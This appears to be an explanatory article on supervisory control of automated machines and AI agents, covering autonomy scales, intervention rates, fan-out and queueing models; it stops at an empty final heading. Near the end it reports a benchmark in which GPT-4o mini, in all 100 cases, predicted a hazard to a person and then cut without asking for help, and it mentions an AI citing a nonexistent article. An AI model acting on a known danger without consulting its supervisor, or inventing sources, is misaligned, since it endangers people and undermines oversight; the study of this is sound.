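# How a machine's level of autonomy affects how often its human supervisors must intervene

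## Supervisory control, levels of autonomy, and what counts as an intervention

How often people who supervise an automated machine step in depends partly on its autonomy level, meaning how much it may decide and do without a person's approval or help. Waymo, a US company, runs driverless taxis whose software can send a question to a remote worker when it meets a confusing situation. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these workers answer the cars' requests but do not watch any car continuously, and the software can use their advice or reject it. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

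That is about 43 cars per worker, but some of the 3,000 cars are presumably parked or charging at any moment, and a staffing ratio doesn't show how often the cars request help. The 70 workers include a US-based Event Response Team that deals with crashes and emergency services. Only that team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). So even at this one company, "a person stepped in" might mean that somebody moved a vehicle after a collision or that somebody gave a suggestion the car did not follow.

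### The supervisor's job

In supervisory control, a person intermittently instructs and monitors a computer that runs the moment-to-moment control of a task. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), which came out of a 1983 workshop held by a committee of the US National Research Council, gives a strict definition and a broad one. Under the strict definition, the computer must close a control loop, which means that it senses the state of the task, acts, senses the result and corrects itself, with only general authorisation and occasional adjustment from the person. Under the broad definition, the computer need only condense raw data into a display, or turn a short command into many detailed movements, without immediate feedback. The supervisor may not know which of these is happening, because everything he or she sees comes through the computer.

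The term "supervisory control" is based on an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. How involved the manager is depends on how intelligent the staff are. Sheridan and Hennessy credit the comparison to work from 1967, so the idea that more capable subordinates need less supervision is nearly as old as the field.

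A supervisor's work can be divided into five functions. Planning is deciding what to hand to the computer and when to shut it down. Instructing is programming those plans into the computer; Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, calls it teaching. Monitoring is watching the automatic operation to check that it is satisfactory. Intervening is interrupting the automatic control loop to stop a task, start another, handle an emergency by hand or make repairs. Learning is using experience to plan better next time. A supervisor may monitor and adjust from moment to moment but revises plans only at long intervals.

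Sheridan's own list has one more step between monitoring and intervening, in which the supervisor discovers that the machine has failed or finished. A six-part version published by HFES, the professional society for human factors research, puts the diagnosis of problems in the same place. This step matters when counting interventions because supervisors will not step in to correct a failure they have not noticed.

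The line between monitoring and intervening is partly a matter of convention. Sheridan and Hennessy treat small changes to a controller's target value as monitoring, so a plant operator who nudges a temperature setting thirty times in a shift has not intervened by their definitions. Comparison across industries is easier with a wider definition, in which an intervention is any act by which a supervisor changes, approves, blocks or advises on what a machine does, and looking without acting is monitoring. By this definition, the plant operator has intervened thirty times. A lift operator who presses "door open" to stop the doors closing on a passenger has intervened once, and so has a Waymo worker whose advice the car rejects.

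### What the autonomy scales grade

The best-known scale of autonomy, from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object and acts if they don't. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first, then reports to the person always (level 7), only when asked (level 8), or only when it decides to (level 9). At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

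The levels differ in who chooses and who authorises within a single decision. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the heading of the original table restricted the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers mostly dropped this restriction and applied the levels to whole systems.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 replaces management by consent, in which the machine acts only after a person approves, with management by exception, in which it acts unless a person vetoes. The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile has a mode for each. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, report that an operator must approve every launch in the semi-automatic mode and has about 15 seconds to reject one in the automatic mode.

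In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replaced the single scale of autonomy with four, one each for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A machine can then rank high on gathering data and low on deciding. Autonomy can also differ between the nested control loops of steering, navigation and mission planning. Separating the four functions is useful because automation early in the sequence affects what a supervisor can judge later. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report preliminary results from military personnel who matched missiles to missions on two displays. With the more detailed display, the users complained of too much work. The more automated display narrowed their choices but did not give them enough detail to understand the problem fully.

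SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5 in its standard J3016. The levels differ in which parts of driving the system performs and who takes over when the system cannot go on. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to respond when it issues a request to intervene. Levels 4 and 5 require no such person, within set conditions at level 4 and everywhere at level 5. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* describes the standard as a simplification negotiated by its stakeholders. The standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, though both act on a car's speed or steering. A system's level also doesn't determine how often people must intervene.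 Two driverless fleets could both be at level 4 while one sends ten times as many questions to its remote staff.

AI agents are software that pursues a task by taking actions on a computer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades their autonomy by the role left to the user. It illustrates the levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI, and keeps the agent's model and tools the same throughout.

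| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises on demand | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share in parallel | Edits the plan, does some tasks, can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, requests changes, can pause the agent but not take over |
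| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve | Supplies passwords, signs off consequential actions |
| 5. Observer | Decides everything and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log, can press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues expect communication to be most frequent at level 2 of this scale, so the number of exchanges can rise between levels 1 and 2 before it falls. They also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action, and a weak agent can run alone on a simple, well-defined task.

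Level numbers from different scales are not equivalent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's scale with an earlier one by Morris and co-workers, in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". Feng's scale uses the same two terms in reverse order because it names the user's role, while Morris's names the AI's.

### The objection to a single scale

Johnson and colleagues argue that a scale of autonomy levels measures a machine's independence but leaves out how people and machines depend on each other. They separate two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency, which is the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. A machine in the middle of the 1978 scale may be able to do every part of the job yet do nothing until a person tells it to. Such a machine is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed,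 so calling it "semi-autonomous" describes neither its ability nor its authority.

The order of the levels is doubtful too. Whoever filters the options holds much of the power if the person choosing has no other way of learning what they are, even though finding options seems a lesser job than choosing among them. A machine's level of autonomy also depends on how large a task is being considered. Some entrants in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US contest for driverless vehicles, could follow a road but could not cope with traffic, so they would be fully autonomous only on a road without traffic. Johnson and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a relation between a machine, a task and a situation, not a property of the machine alone.

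In one of their examples, designers let a machine go straight from finding options to selecting one, without waiting for a person's request. This removes a human step and raises the machine's level of autonomy. But the person no longer sees the options the machine passed over, so they have less information for deciding whether to stop it. If they then intervene less often, it may be because they know less.

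Some practitioners have come to distrust scales of automation levels for more practical reasons. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on several airlines that first prescribed a strict hierarchy of levels to their pilots. The airlines dropped it after some experience because pilots select autopilot, autothrottle and other features independently and in combinations that have no natural order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

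Defenders of the scales reply that they still help to describe authority. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises a 2018 journal issue in which specialists debated the question. Endsley held that levels remain useful within a broader model. Cummings saw no use for them in design beyond classifying systems, and Naikar thought they described "who does what" but missed who could do what. Even the critics, then, accept the scales as labels, and people who write rules still use them that way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels using four dimensions of authority. A report by Senator Markey's office on the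 remote staff of driverless-car companies calls for stricter safeguards for remote assistance when a car has no safety driver than when it has one behind the wheel.

Johnson and colleagues seem right that a designer cannot tell from a level of autonomy how a change will affect the joint work of person and machine. Their objection applies less to using levels to record what a machine is permitted to do, provided that the record names the task. Whether levels also predict human performance is a separate dispute that experiments have to settle.

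Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, show how to tie permissions to interventions without a single grade for the whole machine. They attach the level to a particular action in a particular situation, so a car might have permission to drive unsupervised on a motorway in clear daylight and not at night. Each of their four levels comes with its own kind of human act:

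- With no autonomy, a person controls the action manually.
- With verified autonomy, a person approves or disapproves the action before the machine attempts it.
- With supervised autonomy, a person watches and may override.
- With unsupervised autonomy, no person takes part.

The machine keeps updating its estimate of how likely each human response is, and plans to minimise a total cost that includes human help. It must ask a person before trying a level of autonomy its permissions exclude. Basich and colleagues define its "true competence" as, roughly, the highest level it can handle without human overrides. The machine has to infer this level from the overrides it receives, and the inference is sound only if supervisors override whenever they should.

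### Needed, requested and carried out

The term "intervention" is used for three different quantities. An intervention is needed if the result would be unacceptable without it, requested if the machine asks for it, and carried out if a person acts. These overlap only in part. A machine can request help with a problem it could have solved, or fail to detect a problem it cannot solve. Feng and colleagues note that it may be hard for an agent to determine which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. A request can also go unanswered. Under the basic design for level 3 driving, the system hands over control an appropriate time after it issues a request, whether or not the driver has responded.

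The Patriot missile system shows that operators may not intervene even when they need to. In March and April 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that the system was managed by exception, meaning that it fired unless an operator vetoed the launch. The operators had 15 seconds to veto and did not. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they admitted that they lacked training on a very complex system. A log of vetoes would not distinguish these two missed interventions from correct launches, because none of them would have a veto recorded.

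The mode of supervision alone can greatly change the number of interventions. Suppose a machine makes 100 proposals, 5 of them bad, and its supervisor recognises only 2 of the bad ones.

| | By consent | By exception |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections needed | 5 | 5 |
| Approvals requested | 100 | 0 |
| Interventions carried out | 100 (98 approvals, 2 refusals) | 2 vetoes |
| Bad proposals that go through | 3 | 3 |

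A manager who switched from consent to exception would see interventions fall by 98 per cent without any improvement in the machine or in the supervisor's attention. In practice, the switch may also change how closely people look. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that operators are more likely to rely on the automation without checking it under exception, while consent can overload them with tasks. Feng and colleagues worry about meaningless rubber-stamping, in which users who have stopped paying attention approve actions they did not intend to. Such an approval is still logged as an intervention, although nobody has judged the action.

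Even with the mode held fixed, a falling count proves little by itself. If one counts only corrections, the bookkeeping is simple:

carried out = needed − missed + unneeded

Suppose a machine needs 50 corrections in one month. Its supervisor makes 45 of them, misses 5, and makes another 15 that are unnecessary, so the log records 60 interventions. The next month the machine again needs 50 corrections, but the supervisor has grown used to it, misses 25, and makes only 5 unnecessary ones, so the log records 30. Logged interventions have halved even though the machine needed just as many corrections, and uncorrected faults have risen from 5 to 25.

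Trust is one likely cause of such a shift. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Operators check a reliable system needlessly if they distrust it, and they let faults pass if they trust an unreliable one. To tell whether the machine has improved or its supervisor has become more trusting, someone has to review the cases in which no one intervened and judge whether anyone should have.

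Researchers can also measure need by deliberately varying how much help an agent gets. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, it tries again with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. The least involvement that suffices determines the agent's level. They describe the aim both as measuring the involvement an agent requests and as finding the minimum it needs, but these differ when an agent asks for too much or too little help. The procedure comes closer to measuring need. It also grades what the agent can do, which is slightly at odds with their view of autonomy as a choice its designers make.

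### The unit of the rate

An intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by a quantity such as hours, miles, actions or tasks, and the choice of divisor can reverse a conclusion. For example, if an agent performs 100 actions an hour and needs 10 interventions per 100 actions, its supervisor must step in 10 times an hour. If a newer agent needs only 2 interventions per 100 actions but performs 1,000 actions an hour, its supervisor must step in 20 times an hour. The newer agent's intervention rate is four fifths lower per action but twice as high per hour.

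The link between the two measures is a multiplication:

interventions per hour = actions per hour × interventions per action

An agent that works ten times as fast must need a tenth as much help per action just to keep its supervisor's hours the same. In this example, that means 1 intervention per 100 actions.

Both figures are valid. If a task takes 100 actions, the older agent finishes one task an hour with 10 interventions, and the newer one finishes ten tasks an hour with 2 interventions each. An employer who pays for finished tasks gains a good deal, while the supervisor is interrupted twice as often. Whether the supervisor also has more work depends on how long each interruption lasts. Ten five-minute interventions take up 50 minutes of an hour, while twenty one-minute interventions take up 20. The length of each interruption also limits fan-out, the number of machines one person can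 supervise at acceptable performance.

When several supervisors oversee several machines, an hourly rate of interventions can refer to the whole fleet or to each supervisor. Waymo reported in February 2026 that its cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. If the cars asked for help once every 100 miles, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would make about 40,000 requests a week, or one for every ten rides. That is about 240 requests an hour across the fleet, and between three and four an hour for each of the 70 workers on duty. If the company then doubled its mileage without adding staff, the rate per mile would not change, but each worker would have twice as many requests to answer.

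## Models of how often one supervisor must look in or help

A supervisor looks in on machines that have not signalled for help and helps machines that need it. Researchers have mostly modelled these two jobs separately. Models of looking in start from how quickly the last reading goes out of date, while models of helping start from how long a machine runs before it needs a person and how long the person then takes. Looking in counts as monitoring rather than intervention, but a supervisor who does it too rarely will miss machines that need intervention and have not signalled for it.

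### How often to look

A person monitoring several instruments can look at only one at a time. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report for NASA, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) tested a theory of how that person divides their time among the instruments. The theory relies on the sampling theorem from communications engineering. According to the theorem, an observer who wants to reconstruct a signal must sample it at twice its bandwidth, which is the highest frequency at which it fluctuates. A gauge whose fastest swings take 20 seconds therefore needs a look every 10 seconds, and one whose fastest swings take 2 seconds needs a look every second.

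The observers in the experiment watched four voltmeters, each driven by random noise of a different bandwidth, and pressed a button when a voltage passed a set level. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, reports that beginners' eye movements varied widely, and a beginner might go round the dials clockwise. After several hours of practice, the observers looked at each meter about as often as the theorem predicts, though they had become less aware of their eye movements. Pilots' eye movements also fitted the theorem well, and better than they fitted the pilots' own accounts of them.

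Moray reports that another researcher, Hamilton, did not find the pattern the rule predicts in a closely related task and suspected that it appears only when observers are working near their limit. People with effort to spare make up conscious strategies instead. The theorem also does not account for the burden of looking or the consequences of an error, and Moray expects operators to favour the more important instruments.

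*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for finding the time between samples that maximises a chosen payoff, assuming the supervisor resets the controls at every sample using the best information available. The procedure uses a Bayesian method to estimate, before the supervisor looks, how much the likely findings would improve the next decision. Looking is worthwhile when the value of that improvement exceeds the cost of looking.

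A much simplified version, offered only as an illustration, shows how the trade-off works. Suppose the supervisor corrects the machine completely at each look, and that the variance of its error (the average squared gap between where it is and where it should be) then grows at a constant rate v. Each look costs c, and error costs k per unit of variance per unit of time. If the looks come at intervals of T, the variance climbs from zero to vT and averages vT/2, so

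cost per unit time = c/T + kvT/2

Frequent looks make the first term large and rare looks make the second one large. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/(kv))

With c = 2, k = 1 and v = 4, and time in hours, the best interval is one hour and the total cost is 4 an hour. If better automation cuts v to a quarter, the best interval doubles to two hours, so the supervisor should look half as often, and the cost falls to 2 an hour. The rest of the improvement goes into smaller errors, with the average variance falling from 2 to 1. The sampling theorem ignores the cost of looking, so it would cut the looks to a quarter for a signal with a quarter of the bandwidth.

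The damage an error does matters as much as the rate of drift. If the improved machine is given work in which errors do four times as much damage, k quadruples and the best interval between checks returns to one hour. An organisation that gives better machines riskier jobs may therefore have to check them just as often as before.

The cost curve is also flat near its lowest point. Looking twice as often as the formula recommends, or half as often, raises the cost to only 25 per cent above the minimum. Supervisors can therefore stray far from the best rate with little penalty, so a model of this kind is better at predicting whether they will look more or less often than at predicting the actual number of looks.

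In *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), people departed from the best sampling strategy in several consistent ways, including a reluctance to choose a long interval even when the best strategy called for it. They had to predict a randomly varying signal and decide when to sample it, and their score combined the cost of the samples with the mean squared error of their settings. *Costly information sampling* (2019) reports a similar result from a pointing task, in which participants adjusted correctly when the cost of information changed but almost all sampled more than was ideal. Moray's review suggests a possible reason, that people are bad at estimating variance and tend to demand too much information. If supervisors at work behave the same way, they will cut back on looking more slowly than is ideal as machines improve. Both experiments, though, kept people busy,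 unlike a long watch over a machine that seldom fails.

People who use AI tools describe similar adjustments. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that how closely they checked an AI's output depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Stakes correspond to k in the formula, shortage of time to c, and confidence to the supervisor's guess at v, while interest has no counterpart. The guess at v can stay wrong for a long time, because a person who seldom checks gets little evidence about errors. One participant had slipped into checking less until the AI cited a nonexistent article, which the participant said "snapped me out of it". Senders and colleagues had already extended their theory to allow for a similar adjustment, by letting the time until the next look depend on the last reading.

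The interval between checks also determines how long an unreported fault lasts. A fault that starts at a random moment between hourly checks goes unnoticed for 30 minutes on average. If the supervisor checks the improved machine only every two hours, its faults may be rarer, but they go unnoticed for an hour on average.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Many machines signal when they need help, and for these the main question is how many of them one person can serve. The usual starting point is a formula for fan-out that *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) traces to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003 and by Crandall, Goodrich and others in 2005:

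fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to restore its performance to that level. If NT is 9 minutes and IT is 1 minute, the supervisor can spend a minute on each of nine other machines while the first runs alone, so one supervisor can handle ten machines.

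The formula also implies how often the supervisor must intervene. Each of these machines needs help once every ten minutes, or six times an hour, so ten of them need 60 interventions an hour. If a new version has a neglect time of 19 minutes, each machine needs help only three times an hour, but fan-out doubles to 20, so the supervisor still intervenes 60 times an hour. At full capacity, the supervisor's hourly count depends only on interaction time. A longer neglect time always reduces interventions per machine, but it reduces the supervisor's total only if the employer doesn't fill the freed time with more machines.

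*FleetScape* (2026), a drone-inspection study, made the calculation with timings from pilot sessions. It estimated that each drone would need a person about once every 263 seconds. Half of these contacts would be take-offs after charging, at about 5 seconds each. The rest would be route changes, at about 51 seconds each, and periods of manual control after a collision warning or the loss of GPS, at about 38 seconds each. The average contact came to 24.81 seconds, and 263 divided by 24.81 gives 10.6 drones per person. (Dividing the interval between contacts by interaction time is the same as NT/IT + 1, provided the interval runs from the start of one contact to the start of the next.) The study then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

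### What waiting does to the number

The basic formula assumes that the supervisor turns to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped this assumption. A machine may have to wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because the supervisor has not noticed that anything is wrong, which can take anything from seconds to minutes. Cummings and Mitchell add these delays together as wait time, WT, and put it alongside interaction time:

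fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If NT is 9 minutes, IT is 1 minute and there is no waiting, this gives 10 machines, as before. An average wait of 1 minute reduces that to 5.5. When Cummings and Mitchell used waiting times from an experiment with simulated aircraft, the predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent.

A machine waiting for help takes up none of the supervisor's time, so the formula isn't a budget of that time. In the example, one minute of waiting stretches each machine's cycle to 11 minutes. The supervisor still spends only one of those minutes on the machine, so one person could in principle keep eleven such machines going. The machines perform worse, though, because each now spends two minutes of every cycle below standard instead of one. Cummings and Mitchell justify the formula by treating a wait as time that somebody should have spent on the machine, and they present the result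 as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a forecast.

Waiting also reduces the number of interventions logged per machine. If it lengthens a machine's cycle from 10 to 11 minutes, the machine receives about five and a half interventions an hour instead of six. A reader of the log could mistake this effect of a slower supervisor for an improvement in the machines.

### When requests arrive at random

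Every machine added to a fleet lengthens the queue for the others, so wait time isn't really a separate input. Senders and colleagues proposed in 1966 that queueing theory could describe an overloaded observer, since an observer attends to one source at a time. The queueing model that best fits a single supervisor is the machine-repair model, or finite-source queue, in which one repairer looks after N machines that break down at random. A machine that is already waiting cannot send another request, so requests slow down as the queue grows, and the queue can never be longer than the fleet.

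Take the same machines again, with an average of 9 minutes between problems and 1 minute of help for each, but let both times vary at random (in the exponential pattern that queueing models usually assume). Let r = IT/NT, which is 1/9 here. The supervisor is idle for a fraction 1/S(N) of the time, where S(0) = 1 and

S(N) = 1 + N × r × S(N − 1)

The supervisor spends the rest of the time handling machines. This share of working time is called utilisation, and the average wait is then N × IT/utilisation − NT − IT.

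| Machines | Utilisation | Average wait (minutes) | Interventions per hour, whole fleet | Interventions per hour, each machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 | 29 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 64% | 1.0 | 38 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 71% | 1.3 | 43 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 | 59 | 3.9 |
| 20 | over 99% | 10.0 | 60 | 3.0 |

Ten machines is the ideal number for one supervisor when requests come in perfect rotation. When requests arrive at random, a machine in a fleet of ten waits two minutes on average and spends a quarter of its time below standard. In a fleet of 20, each machine gets half as many interventions an hour as a machine with its own supervisor, even though its software is the same and it runs just as long before each problem.

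The queue model also gives the wait time needed for the Cummings and Mitchell formula. With six machines, the average wait is about 0.7 minutes, which gives a limit of 6.2 machines. With seven, the wait is nearly a minute and the limit falls to 5.6. Six is therefore the largest fleet that stays within the formula's limit.

Even this is optimistic. The model assumes that machines fail independently, but bad weather might stop several drones at once. It also assumes that the supervisor notices every request immediately.

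### The 70 per cent limit

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. The basic fan-out formula allows the supervisor to be busy 100 per cent of the time. Ten machines that each need one minute of help in every ten would take up all of the supervisor's time, so a 70 per cent limit reduces the formula's maximum from ten machines to seven. The limit is still seven if machines need help at random times, because seven machines keep the supervisor busy 64 per cent of the time and eight raise that to 71 per cent.

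A supervisor at the limit has 18 minutes an hour free, or about two and a half minutes for each of the seven machines. That time has to cover bursts of requests and everything the formula leaves out, including checks on machines that haven't asked for help. The 70 per cent limit comes from observed human performance, so it may well differ between tasks. The queue has no threshold at that point, since waits grow steadily both below and above it.

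For urgent work, the limit can be far too high. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) models remote supervisors of driverless cars that are merging with other traffic. These cars cannot wait, so any car that needs supervision while all the supervisors are busy goes without it. For a single supervisor, the share of requests lost is a/(1 + a), where a is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the average handling time in hours. If handling every request would take half of the supervisor's time, a is 0.5 and the supervisor misses a third of the requests, despite being idle two thirds of the time.

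If two supervisors pool two such streams of requests, the share of requests lost in the same model falls from a third to a fifth, because one supervisor can take a request while the other is busy. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) applies this idea to three counties, comparing a separate team for each with one team for all three. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, treat the size of a remote support centre as a trade-off between the number of staff, the reliability of the service and the safety of the vehicles. For urgent requests, utilisation is a poor measure of whether there are enough supervisors, and the share of requests that nobody answers is a better one.

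### How autonomy changes each term

Cummings and Mitchell expect more autonomy to lengthen neglect time and shorten interaction time and waits. The effect on neglect time is the least controversial. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan for itself and 1.66 for one that could not. Fan-out is the inverse of the share of the operator's time that one robot takes, so these figures correspond to about 43 per cent of the operator's time for the robot that could plan and 60 per cent for the one that could not.

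Interaction time may increase with autonomy, because the problems that automation removes are often the easy ones. Suppose that 80 of every 100 requests take half a minute and the other 20 take three minutes, for an average of one minute. If a new version of the software handles all the easy cases by itself, requests come a fifth as often, but the average rises to three minutes.

| | Old version | New version |
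|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 9 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Interaction time | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Interventions per machine per hour | 6 | 1.25 |
| Fan-out, without waiting | 10 | 16 |
| Interventions per hour at that fan-out | 60 | 20 |

Interventions per machine fall by 79 per cent, but the number of machines one person can handle (fan-out) rises by only 60 per cent. A manager who relied on the first figure alone and assigned five times as many machines would badly overload the supervisor. If interaction time had stayed at one minute, fan-out would have risen to 46.

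The *FleetScape* timings give a less artificial example. If the drones could take off after charging without a person's help, contacts per drone would halve. But each take-off needs only five seconds of help, so removing these contacts would raise the average contact length from about 25 seconds to 45. Fan-out would rise only from 10.6 to 11.8, which means a supervisor could take on about one more drone.

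Interaction time includes the time a supervisor spends working out what a machine has been doing. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this effort to switching, since an operator who has been concentrating on one vehicle must rebuild a mental picture of the next. They could not measure this time separately because mouse clicks record when an operator selects a vehicle, but not when the operator understands its situation. A supervisor probably has more to catch up on after a machine has run alone for 45 minutes than after nine, so catching up may use some of the time that autonomy saves.

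Autonomy affects the two sources of waiting differently. More autonomy shortens queues by making requests rarer, but a supervisor with little to do may become bored or complacent and take longer to notice a problem. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, conclude that the need to stay aware of events puts a clear upper limit on the number of vehicles one person can supervise. The basic formula has no such limit, because fan-out keeps rising with neglect time. The version with waiting produces such a limit only if waits grow along with neglect time. For example, if neglect time rose from 9 to 45 minutes and the average wait from one minute to five, with interaction time still at one minute, fan-out would rise only from 5.5 to 8.5.

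Fan-out can also change when autonomy does not. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* points out that an operator who sends one command to many robots spends less time on each. In a test of *ParallelPilot* (2026), an interface for programmers who run several AI coding agents at once, participants expected that it would let them comfortably supervise 1.44 more agents. That figure is not a measured capacity, but it illustrates why a larger fleet per person is weak evidence that the machines have become more capable.

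### When a machine should ask

A machine that decides when to call for help partly controls its own neglect time, which the fan-out formulas treat as a fixed property. In the competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues, the machine chooses an action and a level of autonomy together. It tries to minimise a total that includes the cost of the action, the cost of operating at that level and the cost to the person. At a level where actions need approval, a refusal leaves the machine where it was, while at a level where the person can override an action already under way, the machine ends up wherever the person takes it.

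A small example with invented times shows how this affects the number of interventions. Suppose that a person takes one minute to approve an action, or 0.3 minutes to watch the machine perform it, plus another five minutes if they have to override it. Suppose also that they catch every mistake either way. If p is the probability of an override, watching takes less time on average when 0.3 + 5p is less than 1, or when p is below 14 per cent. If the machine improved enough to lower p from 15 to 13 per cent, the system would switch from an approval for every action to an override for about one in eight, and interventions would fall by 87 per cent. In a system like this, the intervention rate can fall in steps even if the machine improves smoothly, and each step may have to wait until a person permits the new level.

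Whether a machine benefits from asking for help depends on the machine as well as on the cost of asking. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a test of how AI models plan tasks for robot arms, assigns a cost to each call for human help and a penalty to failures. On electrical tasks, letting the models ask for help raised their success rates by 3 to 21 percentage points and reduced the average total cost by 13.5 to 27.5 per cent. The gains varied by model. In one comparison, the option reduced the cost for GPT-4o mini from 10,100 to 5,800 but raised it for the larger GPT-4o from 10,200 to 10,750.

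In all 100 recorded cases of a fruit-cutting task in the same benchmark, GPT-4o mini predicted a hazard involving a person and then cut without asking for the help it needed. GPT-4o did so in 12 of 100. Both models are old by 2026, but the gap between recognising a danger and asking about it matters wherever the machine decides when to call its supervisor.

A request is also wasted if the person cannot help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, applied this idea to a robot that explores tunnels under remote supervision. Its learned policy considers how much progress the robot is likely to make alone and how much after a person steps in. Simple systems of this kind use fixed thresholds, and the one used for comparison called the operator if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds.

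Jiang and colleagues trained the policy on 134 simulated missions, rewarding requests that led to progress and penalizing those that did not. When nobody answered a request, the robot was rewarded for asking if it stayed stuck and penalized if it freed itself. This is a practical test of whether help was needed, though it works only when some requests go unanswered. In simulation and in trials with people, the learned policy made exploration more efficient and reduced unnecessary alerts. It also supported novices better without making experts perform worse.

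Under such a policy, the request rate depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. Two identical robots in identical tunnels might request help at different rates because one has an expert supervisor. A robot with a poor supervisor may not request help even when it is stuck.

The timing of a request for help affects which errors the operator makes. Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues adapted the terms of the fan-out formula in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* to predict, moment by moment, whether an operator would fail to steer a simulated aircraft away from a hazard. Their system tracked the operator's eyes and flashed a cue when a failure seemed likely. When a simpler system gave the cue as soon as the aircraft was on course for a hazard, operators made more errors of memory and planning. They had enough time that they could look at the problem, turn to something else and forget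 to come back. Later cues led to more errors of perception, in which operators did not notice the problem in time.

When one person supervises several AI agents, the agents compete for that person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each lack one piece of information. In each period an agent can search existing records for it or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it, and it can also ask the person, who is available only some of the time. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point asking becomes the better choice. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the records contain the answer, and a single search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. That probability falls to 0.21 after one failure, 0.14 after two and 0.08 after three.

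Wang and colleagues found that an agent with more work it can do unaided may be better off asking for help sooner. Searching takes time it could spend on that work, whereas after asking it can keep working while it waits for an answer. Having more to do independently can therefore increase the demand on the person, which is the opposite of what the fan-out formula would suggest. The formula's neglect time measures how long an agent can go without a person, but an agent that could go for a long time may still do better by asking early.

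They also show that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately can always be optimal, because the cost of answering one question depends on which others are waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, so it leaves out cases where an agent finds the wrong answer in the records and never asks.

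### When distance limits contact

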